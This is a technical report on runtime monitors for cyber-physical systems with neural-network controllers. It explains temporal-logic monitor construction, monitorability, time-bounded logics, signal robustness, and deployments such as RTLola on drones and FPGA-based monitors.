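# Runtime monitors for learned controllers, derived from specifications or learned from data

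## What a runtime monitor does for a learned controller

A runtime monitor is a program, or sometimes a hardware circuit, that reads data from a running system and raises an alarm when the system is unsafe or about to become unsafe. This report covers monitors for cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft, robots and insulin pumps, in which software uses sensors and actuators to control a physical process. Many of these systems now have a learned controller, in which a trained model, often a neural network, chooses the actions or interprets the sensor data used to choose them.

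Engineers can build a monitor for such a system by writing a requirement in a formal language and having an algorithm generate the monitor from it (a specification-based monitor), or by fitting a decision rule to recorded or simulated runs (a learning-based monitor). Either kind can raise a false alarm or fail to warn of a crash. Whether a monitor is worth installing depends on how often it makes each error, how early it warns, and what engineers can guarantee about those numbers.

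### The control loop

Sensors measure the physical process, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and the actuators carry out the command, which changes the process that the sensors measure next. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in discrete time steps. If $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\pi$ is the trained network, the action is $a_t = \pi(x_t)$ and the next state is $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$, where $f$ describes the physics. Some states form an unsafe set, and the system is safe if no run from a permitted starting state enters it.

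A controller that relies on a camera does not receive the exact state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies an emergency-braking system whose state consists of the distance to a stationary obstacle and the car's speed. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, and another turns that estimate and the true speed into a braking command. Lighting and weather change the image without changing the distance, so the same physical situation can produce different commands. Errors also affect later images, because if the first network overestimates the distance, the car brakes too gently and is closer to the obstacle when the camera takes the next image.

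Newer systems chain together more learned components, for planning and reasoning as well as perception. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information can be lost or distorted at each boundary between components, so a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly.

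### What verification in advance leaves open

Instead of monitoring a system, one can try to prove beforehand that it cannot reach an unsafe state. Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018) note in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* that this problem is generally undecidable for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, so no algorithm settles every case. Practical tools compute an outer approximation, a set certain to contain every state the system can reach. The system is proved safe if this set contains no unsafe states, but an overlap is inconclusive because the set may also include states the system cannot reach.

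Verification tools have become good. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) ran six of them on 12 benchmark problems with neural controllers. Their own tool certified an adaptive cruise control with six state variables over 50 time steps in half a second. It certified six of the eight problems whose requirement holds. No tool settled the other two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. All the benchmark controllers read the exact state.

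Verification takes much more computation when the system includes a camera. For the emergency-braking system, Akinwande and colleagues divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With grayscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failing run in each of the other 3,464, which took 1,043 GPU-hours in total. Some of the failing cells presumably start too fast and too close for any brakes to stop the car in time. With colour images, 550 GPU-hours settled a little over 80% of the cells. These results are impressive, but the camera has only 1,024 pixels, and the proof uses a generative model, trained on simulated frames, to produce the image for each state. No theorem connects those images to what a real camera records.

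The surroundings can also change after the proof. Lv and colleagues address this problem for barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that is zero or negative at every permitted start and positive throughout the unsafe set. It also satisfies $B(x_{t+1}) \le \lambda B(x_t)$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so $B$ never becomes positive during a run, and no run reaches the unsafe set. If a new obstacle appears where $B$ is negative, the certificate no longer proves that runs avoid the enlarged unsafe set, even though the controller hasn't changed. Their method repairs the certificate around the obstacle, and the controller too where necessary, in tens of seconds on average. That is fast enough for an inspection robot that will pass the same obstacle tomorrow, but too slow for a car that will reach an obstacle in two seconds.

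All of this depends on knowing what to prove. A minimum distance is easy to write as a formula, but a formal specification for a perception network is "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write, according to *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems. Nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a car. In *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* (2016), Maler argues more broadly that engineers of physical systems never have an explicit division of all behaviours into good and bad, and that their models are only useful approximations. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) counted environment modelling, formal specification and computational engines among its five main challenges. Ten years later, the challenges listed in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still include scalability, the limited range of properties that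 engineers can express for neural networks, and the difficulty of producing correct abstractions of the environment for controllers trained by trial and error.

### A running example and the basic terms

Suppose a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. A sensor measures the gap once a second, from 0 to 4 seconds, and returns 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 metres.

Those five readings are a trace, the time-ordered record of a system's states or sensor readings during one run. The rule "the gap is always more than 5 metres" is a specification, a formal statement of which traces are acceptable. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". The verdict is the monitor's output at a given moment, which can be satisfied, violated, undecided, or a number such as a probability.

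For the first four readings, the right verdict is "undecided". "Satisfied" would be premature at 12 metres because a later reading may still break the rule, and an "always" rule stays open to violation as long as the drive can continue. At 4 metres the verdict becomes "violated", and no later reading can change it. If the gap closed steadily, this verdict comes slightly late, since the gap passed 5 metres at 3.5 seconds, between two readings. Sánchez and colleagues list this among the field's open problems: specification languages assume continuous time and perfect measurement, while a real monitor receives noisy samples and has no sensor for some variables.

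A false alarm is an alarm raised when the system is safe. A missed detection is the absence of an alarm when the system is or becomes unsafe. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous because papers disagree on which outcome is positive. For Leucker and Schallhart, the verdict "true" means that the run meets its requirement, so a wrong "true" is a missed detection. In medical testing, a positive result means that the test has found the disease, so by that convention a false positive is a false alarm.

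A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per step or per run. Runs in the emergency-braking benchmark last 238 steps, so a monitor that raises a false alarm at one step in a thousand will disturb about 21% of safe runs if its errors are independent. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps the probability of any false alarm during a run below a level the user chooses, whenever the run stops. Here an alarm is false only if the certificate's condition still held when the monitor raised it.

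### Monitoring beside testing, proof and fallback

Leucker and Stolz, in *Runtime Verification*, define testing as examining a subset of a system's behaviours, which can reveal errors but cannot prove their absence. Testers choose the inputs, mostly before release. A monitor checks whatever run occurs, for as long as the system operates, so Leucker and Schallhart call monitoring a kind of "testing forever".

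A runtime monitor checks one run of the real system, while verification in advance covers every run of a model. Checking one run is a much easier computation, but it doesn't prove that the next run will obey the specification. In the textbook case, where finite automata describe both the system and the specification, checking that all of the system's traces obey the specification is PSPACE-complete, and every known algorithm for such problems can take exponential time. Checking a single trace takes polynomial time. A monitor also needs no model of the controller, so the size of the neural network doesn't affect how hard monitoring is. For these reasons, *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) uses monitoring as a lighter alternative to formal verification for neural controllers.

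In practice, engineers combine proof, testing and monitoring. A proof usually rests on assumptions about the environment, and a monitor can check during operation whether they hold. Testing helps set thresholds that no formula supplies, such as how uncertain a distance estimate may become before someone should intervene. Zheng and colleagues give testing this role, and add that a threshold found this way is empirical evidence, not a guarantee.

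A monitor does not itself change what the system does. When it raises an alarm, a human operator or a fallback controller responds. The fallback is a simpler, trusted controller that brakes the car or holds the drone in a hover. Monitoring and intervention can fail separately. The fallback may react too slowly to a correct alarm, or stop the car perfectly after a false one. Papers on "shielding" treat monitoring and intervention as one mechanism, so the safety they report measures both together.

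Monitors are much older than the theory about them. Maler traces them to the industrial revolution, or at least the electrical one, and gives a car's speed and fuel indicators as everyday examples. The name "runtime verification" dates from a 2001 workshop on the area between formal verification and testing. Around the same time, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu, at NASA's Ames Research Center, were checking single runs of Java programs against formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. The method grew out of model checking, which verifies finite-state models automatically and exhaustively, and it uses the same technique of turning a formula into an automaton. Maler and others later extended it to real-valued signals, at first for analog circuits. In 2018, Sánchez and colleagues listed physical systems with machine-learned components as an open challenge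 for the field.

### Four things an alarm can mean

An alarm from the monitor in the following car may mean that the car has already violated its requirement, as it has at 4 seconds, when the gap is 4 metres. If the sensor is accurate, such an alarm is indisputable. It is of limited use for prevention, but it can still reduce the damage, as when a car fires its airbag on detecting a collision.

An alarm may instead mean that a violation is coming. Maler recommends raising a flag when a quantity gets alarmingly close to its limit, while there is still time to steer away. A straight line through the readings 12 and 10 puts the gap at 5 metres at 3.5 seconds, so an alarm at 1 second gives 2.5 seconds of warning. If the car ahead then speeds up and the gap never falls below 6 metres, the alarm was false judged by the outcome, but one could argue that the danger was real and luck removed it. An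 evaluation therefore has to set a prediction horizon (how far ahead the monitor predicts violations) beforehand and specify whether it counts what happened or what could have happened.

An alarm can also concern the action the controller has just chosen. At 3 seconds the gap is 6 metres and shrinking by 2 metres per second. If the car ahead holds its speed, the follower must slow by 2 metres per second within the remaining 1 metre of margin, which requires braking harder than $2^2/(2 \times 1) = 2$ m/s². A command to brake at 1 m/s² is therefore unsafe, although the car has not yet broken a rule. One second earlier, the margin was 3 metres and braking at anything above about 0.67 m/s² would have been enough, so the same command was safe. This kind of monitor checks the state and action together and can block a command before the actuators carry it out, but someone has to supply a model of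 how the cars move.

An alarm may also mean only that the input is unlike the training data. Suppose low sun floods the camera at time 0, when the gap is 12 metres. The car is in no danger, but a monitor for unfamiliar inputs raises an alarm, and the network's distance estimate deserves less trust than usual. If the gap instead closes from 12 to 4 metres in ordinary daylight traffic, the camera images may resemble thousands of training images, and the monitor then raises no alarm. Under the 5-metre rule, these cases count as one false alarm and one missed detection, even though the monitor correctly identified whether the input was familiar in both.

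Much of the disagreement over which kind of monitor works better arises because evaluators differ on which of these meanings they use. Zheng and colleagues want each alarm to point to a stated assumption or safety condition, rather than have the monitor act as a free-standing anomaly detector. Such alarms are easier to explain and check, but the monitor doesn't cover hazards that nobody thought to state.

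### Obtaining each kind of monitor for the car

To build a specification-based monitor, an engineer writes a formula such as "always, gap greater than 5 metres" in a temporal logic, and an algorithm compiles it into a monitor. This monitor makes one comparison per reading and raises an alarm at 4 seconds. It needs no training data, and anyone can see what it checks by reading the formula. Changing the threshold from 5 to 7 metres moves the alarm to 3 seconds, but also sets it off every time the gap dips to 6.5 metres and recovers.

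To build a learning-based monitor, the engineer collects many real or simulated drives and labels each moment by whether the gap fell to 5 metres or less within, say, the next three seconds. The engineer then trains a classifier to predict these labels from sensor readings or camera images, and picks an alarm threshold using drives kept out of the training. In the example, the label at time 0 is "safe", because the gap is still 6 metres three seconds later, and the label at 1 second is "danger". A perfect classifier would therefore sound the alarm at 1 second, when the gap is 10 metres, three seconds before the compiled formula does. How closely a real classifier matches this depends on the drives it was trained on.

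The two kinds of monitor overlap. The learned monitor depends on a specification because its training labels came from the 5-metre rule. A monitor derived from a specification needs a learned component when it receives only camera images, because its formula uses distances in metres, which must first be estimated from pixels. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) trains a network to predict the quantities used in the rules, then evaluates the rules on those predictions. This method can handle a new rule from the same family without retraining, unlike a network trained to predict the verdict on one formula.

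## Turning a temporal-logic formula into a monitor

A monitor for "the gap is always more than 5 metres" needs one comparison per reading and no memory. Requirements about order or timing are harder to monitor, because the verdict depends on what happened earlier in the run. Engineers write such requirements in a temporal logic, and an algorithm computes what the monitor has to store.

### Linear temporal logic

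The standard language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Its formulas start from predicates, basic conditions that are true or false at each time step, such as "the road is clear". The connectives "not", "and" and "or" combine predicates, and four temporal operators refer to the later steps of an infinite trace:

- $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ ("next") holds at step $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at step $i+1$.
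- $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") holds at step $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ or some later step.
- $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ ("always") holds at step $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ and every later step.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") holds at step $i$ if $\psi$ holds at some step $k \ge i$ and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ to $k-1$.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. If $a$ stands for "the car accelerates" and $c$ for "the road is clear", then "do not accelerate until the road is clear" becomes $\neg a\,\mathbf{U}\,c$. The car may accelerate at the step when the road becomes clear, since $\neg a$ only has to hold before that step. The formula also requires the road to become clear eventually, so a car that waits forever at a blocked road violates it, although drivers would not consider this a mistake. The "weak until" operator drops this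 requirement.

### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor only ever has the readings so far. In 2011, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, gave the standard answer, which is to consider every possible future. For a finite trace $u$ and a formula $\varphi$, the verdict is

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of $u$ satisfies $\varphi$;
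- violated, if no infinite continuation of $u$ satisfies $\varphi$;
- undecided, in all other cases.

With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to output one of them while the car is still waiting. "Violated" would be a false alarm, and "satisfied" would be premature because the driver may still pull out too early.

A monitor can't check infinitely many futures at every step, so the construction analyzes them before the run starts. It first translates the formula and its negation into separate Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, with transitions that depend on the current reading, and it accepts an infinite trace if some path for that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often.

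An automaton for $\neg a\,\mathbf{U}\,c$ needs two states, "waiting" and "done". It can stay in "waiting" on any reading without acceleration, and can move to "done" on any reading with a clear road. It then stays in "done", which is the only accepting state. The automaton for the negation also has two states, "blocked" and "broken". While the road is not clear, it stays in "blocked" if the car does not accelerate and moves permanently to "broken" if it does. Both states are accepting, because waiting forever also violates the formula. If the road becomes clear while the automaton is in "blocked", it has no available transition.

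The algorithm then performs an emptiness check, which tests whether the automaton can accept at least one infinite trace from each state. It can exactly when the state can reach a loop containing an accepting state. The whole check takes linear time. The algorithm discards the states that fail, but in the example all four pass. After this step, a finite trace can be extended to satisfy the formula exactly when it leads to at least one remaining state of the formula's automaton, and to violate the formula exactly when it leads to at least one remaining state of the negated formula's automaton.

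The automata may still have more than one possible next state. If the road is clear and the car does not accelerate, the first automaton can either stay in "waiting" or move to "done". Determinisation removes this choice by building a new automaton in which each state is the set of all states the original could be in, here {waiting, done}.

The last step combines the two deterministic automata into one product machine. It outputs "violated" if the formula's automaton has no possible state left, "satisfied" if the negation's automaton has none left, and "undecided" otherwise. For the road example, the product has four reachable states. Two of them output "satisfied" forever, so a standard minimisation algorithm merges them.

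The finished monitor has three states. It starts in "undecided" and stays there as long as the road is not clear and the car does not accelerate. If the car accelerates while the road is not clear, the monitor moves to "violated". If the road becomes clear, it moves to "satisfied", whether or not the car accelerates at that step. It never leaves either state once it gets there. Bauer and colleagues obtain the same machine for the software rule that a program must not start a thread until it has finished initialising.

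"Weak until" also produces this machine. The two formulas differ only when a car waits forever, and no finite trace can show that the wait will never end.

Because the verdict depends only on which futures remain possible, the monitor reaches it at the earliest possible step, however the formula is written. Some other methods depend on the formula's syntax. The formula $\mathbf{G}(p \vee \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{false})$ means the same as $\mathbf{G}\,p$, since "false" never becomes true, but Bauer and colleagues show that violating it never produces the kind of evidence these methods rely on. If the predicates are correct, the three-valued monitor raises no false alarms relative to its formula and misses only violations that no finite trace reveals.

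### How large the monitor gets

Translating a formula of length $n$ into Büchi automata can produce exponentially many states, and determinisation can add a second exponential, so the monitor may have $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states. For scale, $2^{2^5}$ is about 4 billion. No algorithm can avoid this growth in general, because some formulas need a doubly exponential number of states even after minimisation.

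Formulas that engineers write produce monitors much smaller than the worst case. Bauer and colleagues took 97 usable LTL formulas from a published survey of real specifications and obtained informative monitors for 54 of them. The number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula, and nearly all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. If a formula would produce a very large monitor, an engineer can avoid the second exponential by keeping the nondeterministic automata and updating the set of possible states during the run, which takes a little more time per reading.

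Monitors of this size fit on cheap hardware. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (2023) tested automaton-based monitors on an Arduino Mega, a hobbyist microcontroller board. Each monitor needed 355 to 1,136 bytes of memory and took 0.13 milliseconds per event on average. By comparison, a controller that acts 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds per step.

### Which formulas can get a final verdict

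For the other 43 formulas, the construction returned a machine with a single state, which outputs "undecided" forever. One such formula is $\mathbf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,s)$, or "every request is eventually answered". If a passenger asked the car to pull over an hour ago and it still hasn't, it could yet do so and answer every later request, which would satisfy the formula. Even if the car has answered every request so far, it could ignore the next one forever, which would violate the formula. Any finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies the formula or in a way that violates it, so a final verdict would never be justified.

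A finite trace is usually called a good prefix if every continuation satisfies the formula, a bad prefix if none does, and an ugly prefix if no finite extension of it is good or bad. After an ugly prefix the monitor can stop, because it can never reach a verdict. Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. "Every request is eventually answered" is not monitorable, because every finite trace is an ugly prefix for it.

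A formula is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. The 5-metre rule is a safety property, and the five readings from 12 down to 4 metres form a bad prefix. A formula is a co-safety property if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, as with $\neg a\,\mathbf{U}\,c$. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable.

Some monitorable formulas are neither safety nor co-safety formulas. Suppose a delivery robot must stay at its dock or in the yard until the gate opens, unless it stays at the dock forever. The robot satisfies the rule once the gate opens, and violates it if it first leaves the yard through a gap in the fence. While the verdict is undecided, one of these can always still happen, so there is no ugly prefix. But if the gate never opens, a robot that circles the yard forever violates the rule without producing a bad prefix, and one that never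 leaves its dock satisfies the rule without producing a good one. A long run of "undecided" verdicts is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour for such a formula, even though the formula is monitorable.

The definition is also too strict for some purposes. "The self-test at start-up passes, and every request is eventually answered" has ugly prefixes, because once the test has passed, no further observations can prove the formula true or false. A monitor is still useful for the first step, where it can catch a failed test. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) describes weak monitorability, which researchers introduced for formulas that fail the stricter definitions but are still useful to monitor.

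Another option is to accept verdicts that are not certain. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) assumes that the system is a Markov chain, whose next state depends only on chance and the current state. Its monitor uses the maximum-likelihood principle to output "true" or "false" with a confidence score, even for formulas like the one about requests. Later readings may overturn these verdicts because they are statistical judgements.

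A final verdict in the three-valued scheme is permanent, because every continuation of a good prefix is good, and likewise for bad prefixes. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) shows that this also holds for monitors that measure the time between events. If a car's gap falls to 4 metres once and then grows to 40, the monitor keeps outputting "violated". But an operator usually wants a fresh verdict at every step, which formulas about the past provide.

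### Formulas about the past

Past-time LTL replaces the operators with ones that refer to earlier steps. "Once $\varphi$" holds if $\varphi$ held at some step up to now. "$\varphi$ since $\psi$", written $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$, holds if $\psi$ held at some step up to now and $\varphi$ has held at every step after that one. Take the rule that the car, after arriving at any junction, may not accelerate until the road has been clear. With $j$ for "the car arrives at a junction", this becomes

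$$a \rightarrow (\neg j\,\mathbf{S}\,c).$$

The monitor stores the truth value of the bracket as one bit, $b$, and updates it from the previous step alone:

$$b_i = c_i \vee (\neg j_i \wedge b_{i-1}),$$

with $b$ false before the run starts. When the car arrives at a blocked junction, $b$ is false. The road clears and $b$ becomes true, so the car may accelerate at the next step. On arrival at a second blocked junction $b$ falls back to false, and if the car accelerates now, the monitor raises an alarm. At the third junction it is ready to check the rule again.

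Each "since" or "once" in a formula requires one stored bit and one such update. The monitor doesn't need an automaton of doubly exponential size, and its verdict is never "undecided" because the formula depends only on what has already happened. Sánchez and colleagues describe one design that checks past-time formulas on a small embedded processor.

These monitors give no more warning than three-valued monitors, and an engineer has to rephrase requirements about the future. For example, "every request is answered within two seconds" becomes "no request has been waiting for more than two seconds".

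### Time bounds

LTL counts steps but has no convenient way to state a deadline. Metric temporal logic attaches an interval to each operator. The formula $\mathbf{F}_{[t_1,t_2]}\,\varphi$ holds at step $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at some step from $i+t_1$ to $i+t_2$, and the bounded versions of "always" and "until" work the same way. With one reading per second, $\mathbf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,s)$ requires an answer to every request within two seconds. Without the deadline, a monitor could never reach a verdict on this formula. The deadline makes it a safety property, because a request followed by two seconds without an answer is a bad prefix. Signal temporal logic applies the same bounds to real-valued signals and can also measure the margin by which a signal meets the requirement.

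*Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) evaluates such operators with a queue. For $\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,s$, the queue holds one entry for each recent step, marked "true", "false" or "maybe". Each new reading adds a "maybe". If the reading contains an answer, every "maybe" up to two steps old becomes "true". If it does not, a "maybe" exactly two steps old becomes "false", because its deadline has passed. Longer formulas chain several queues, following the formula's structure. The memory and the longest wait for a verdict both depend on the time bounds, so engineers know them in advance.

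This bookkeeping relies on readings that arrive at fixed intervals. Schwenger (2020), in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that if requests can arrive at any moment, a monitor for "every request must be granted within one second" has to store the arrival time of every request in the past second, and there may be any number of them. This is true if each request needs its own grant, but if one grant answers all outstanding requests, the monitor can detect a violation by storing only the arrival time of the oldest unanswered one. Engineers of embedded systems still have reason to worry about memory, because a monitor that runs out of it in flight is itself a hazard.

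One remedy is to check an approximation that needs only constant memory, but it can miss violations. Schwenger considers a barometer that must deliver 9 to 11 readings per second, with a monitor that counts them once a second. If the barometer delivers 3, 7, 7 and 3 readings in successive half-seconds, the monitor counts 10 in each full second and raises no alarm, although the two middle half-seconds together contained 14.

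### Earlier verdicts from a model of the system

The three-valued monitor allows for every conceivable future, including those that physics or the system's design rules out. Suppose a model of the following car limits its braking to 1.5 m/s² and has the car ahead hold its speed. At 3 seconds the gap is 6 metres and closing at 2 metres per second. Even at full braking, the gap shrinks by another $2^2/(2 \times 1.5) \approx 1.3$ metres and ends below 5 metres. Every future in the model violates the rule, so a monitor that uses the model can output "violated" at 3 seconds, one second before the ordinary monitor. If the model also lets the car ahead speed up, the verdict at 3 seconds is "undecided" again.

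The predictive semantics of LTL changes the definition of the three verdicts by replacing "every infinite continuation" with "every continuation that the model allows". The algorithm combines an automaton for the model separately with the automata for the formula and its negation, then checks whether each combination still has an accepted future.

In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) apply the method to a simulated rover that measures radiation at five waypoints in a nuclear waste store. If a reading is orange or red, the rover must abort the mission and return to the entrance. Their model, which engineers had already written at design time, describes the permitted order of events. The monitor checks each new event against the model and rejects the run if the event isn't allowed. As long as the run conforms, the monitor also uses the model to restrict the futures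 it considers.

In a run with a red reading, the monitor determined at event 9 that the mission could no longer succeed, two events before the rover reported the abort. One event before the abort, it also determined that the run satisfies "dangerous radiation is eventually followed by an abort". That formula has the same form as "every request is eventually answered", and without a model, no finite trace is enough for a final verdict on it. Making that verdict possible is a more important benefit of the model here than the few events of advance warning.

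The largest gain in the rover tests was eight events, for the requirement that the rover visit all five waypoints. This figure overstates the method's advantage, because the fifth visit settles the requirement with or without a model, so the ordinary three-valued monitor would give its verdict at the same event. The eight events measure how much longer the rover took to report that its mission was complete.

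Prediction is also slow. On the rover, the monitor took 1.84 milliseconds per event. On densely connected artificial models, the predictive part alone took about 65 milliseconds per event with 100 states and about 0.7 seconds with 200, after more than six minutes of preparation. Ferrando and colleagues attribute this to their implementation and expect a faster one to help.

The harder limitation is the reliance on a model. Every early verdict assumes that the system will keep behaving as the model describes, so the prediction doesn't account for a jammed wheel or a failed sensor. A trained network also doesn't come with a finite model of its behaviour. Engineers can write one for the mission logic around the network, such as which waypoint may follow which, but the predictions then cover the mission rather than the network's next mistake.

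### RTLola on drones

Checks on aircraft often need arithmetic that LTL lacks, such as averages or the distance to a boundary. The specification language RTLola treats sensor data as streams, and engineers write formulas that compute new streams from existing ones. They also define triggers, which are conditions that raise an alarm. One trigger in the drone specifications fires if the GPS receiver delivered fewer than 10 readings in the past three seconds. Another fires if more than 12 readings in the past five seconds were based on fewer than nine satellites.

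RTLola formulas refer only to present and past values, and the compiler calculates before the flight how much memory the monitor will need. To update a two-minute average once a second, the monitor stores 120 partial results, however many readings arrive. The language excludes formulas that would need unbounded memory. Schwenger reports that even the interpreter, a slower version for trying out specifications without compiling them, handles an event in 1.5 microseconds.

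*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes how the German Aerospace Center tried Lola, RTLola's predecessor, on its ARTIS research drones. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) then built monitors for the largest of these aircraft, a helicopter called superARTIS. They compiled three specifications for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. None needed more than 600 bytes of memory or 2.1 watts at peak load, about as much power as a small Raspberry Pi computer. Because the monitor has its own chip, it can't take processor time or memory from the flight controller.

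The team tested the monitor by replaying recorded data at the original speed through a copy of the aircraft's computer. In data from a reconnaissance flight, the monitor detected all 12 crossings of the virtual fence around the permitted area. For another recording, people had pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed yard, where walls reflect GPS signals. The monitor raised 113 alarms about the GPS data and another 36 because the GPS and accelerometer readings did not match. The alarms were correct about the GPS data, which had speed errors of up to 1.5 metres per second, but all 149 were false as warnings of danger to the aircraft. Many also had the same cause, such as too few satellites in range, so there were fewer separate faults than alarms.

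Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, applied the method in industry with Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft. They ran monitors during a test flight of a cargo drone and sent the verdicts to the remote pilot's ground station. Their fence monitor also estimates the time until the drone will cross the boundary, so it can warn the pilot beforehand. The team's main engineering lesson was that the specifications stayed the same from log files through simulation to flight, but each stage delivered its data in a different format, so they built a separate layer to translate it. *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) later extended the method so that a monitor can look up information in databases during a run without pausing for the answer.

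### Monitors in hardware

R2U2 is another monitoring system for aircraft and spacecraft, and its language is a version of LTL in which every temporal operator has a finite time bound. Sánchez and colleagues describe an installation in which R2U2 ran on an FPGA already aboard an unmanned aircraft. It only read the data passing between the aircraft's components, so the engineers added no hardware and did not change the flight software. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) cites further applications to NASA's humanoid robot Robonaut2, a sounding rocket and the communications system of a small satellite.

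Changing the formula on an FPGA can be slow. Schwenger reports that turning an RTLola specification into an FPGA configuration usually takes more than half an hour. Hebballi and colleagues avoid this with a fixed circuit of general-purpose units and queues of the kind described above. Loading a new formula changes only the units' settings and the connections between units. This took 41 clock cycles in a simulation of a small version, and verdicts for two short formulas then arrived 8 and 11 cycles after the readings they referred to.

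The largest design handles 16 predicates, 16 operators and time bounds of up to 256 steps. It would occupy 0.55 mm², about 0.14% of a typical processor chip, and take in 1.25 billion readings per second. These figures come from design software, not a manufactured chip. At full speed, 256 steps last a fifth of a microsecond, which suits a monitor that checks every instruction of a processor. For a car with 20 sensor readings per second, 256 steps cover almost 13 seconds, and the Arduino would have been fast enough.

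A safety monitor also has to be free of bugs. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors written in Copilot, a language that compiles to C. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), the monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying the monitors, the team supplied a mathematical proof that the generated C code matches the specification. It relied on randomised tests and measurements as evidence that the monitors would stay within their time and memory limits and would not crash.

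## Measuring how close a signal is to a violation

The three-valued monitor for the 5-metre rule outputs "undecided" whether the gap is 12 metres or 5.1 metres. Formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, also have a numerical value, called robustness, that measures the margin by which a signal satisfies or violates them.

### Syntax

An STL predicate compares a function of the signals with zero. If $d$ is the gap in metres, "the gap is more than 5 metres" becomes $d - 5 > 0$. Engineers usually choose constants such as the 5 themselves, though algorithms can also learn them from recorded runs. The grammar is

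$$\varphi ::= f(x) > 0 \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,$$

so a formula is a predicate, a negation, an "and" of two formulas, or an "until" with a time interval. The remaining operators are abbreviations. "Or" comes from "not" and "and", $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ is short for $\mathit{true}\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, and $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ for $\neg\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\neg\varphi$. They mean the same as in metric temporal logic, except that time may be continuous.

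### Computing the robustness

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed the measure for metric temporal logic, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, adapted it to STL. The robustness $\rho(\varphi, t)$ of a formula at time $t$ follows the formula's structure:

$$\begin{aligned}
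\rho(f(x) > 0,\ t) &= f(x_t)\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\ t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\ t) &= \min(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t))\\
\rho(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2,\ t) &= \max(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t))\\
\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')\\
\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')\\
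\rho(\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2, t'),\ \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t')} \rho(\varphi_1, t'')\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

"And" takes the minimum of its parts' scores because one failing part violates the whole formula, and "always" takes the minimum over time for the same reason. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one satisfied part or moment is enough.

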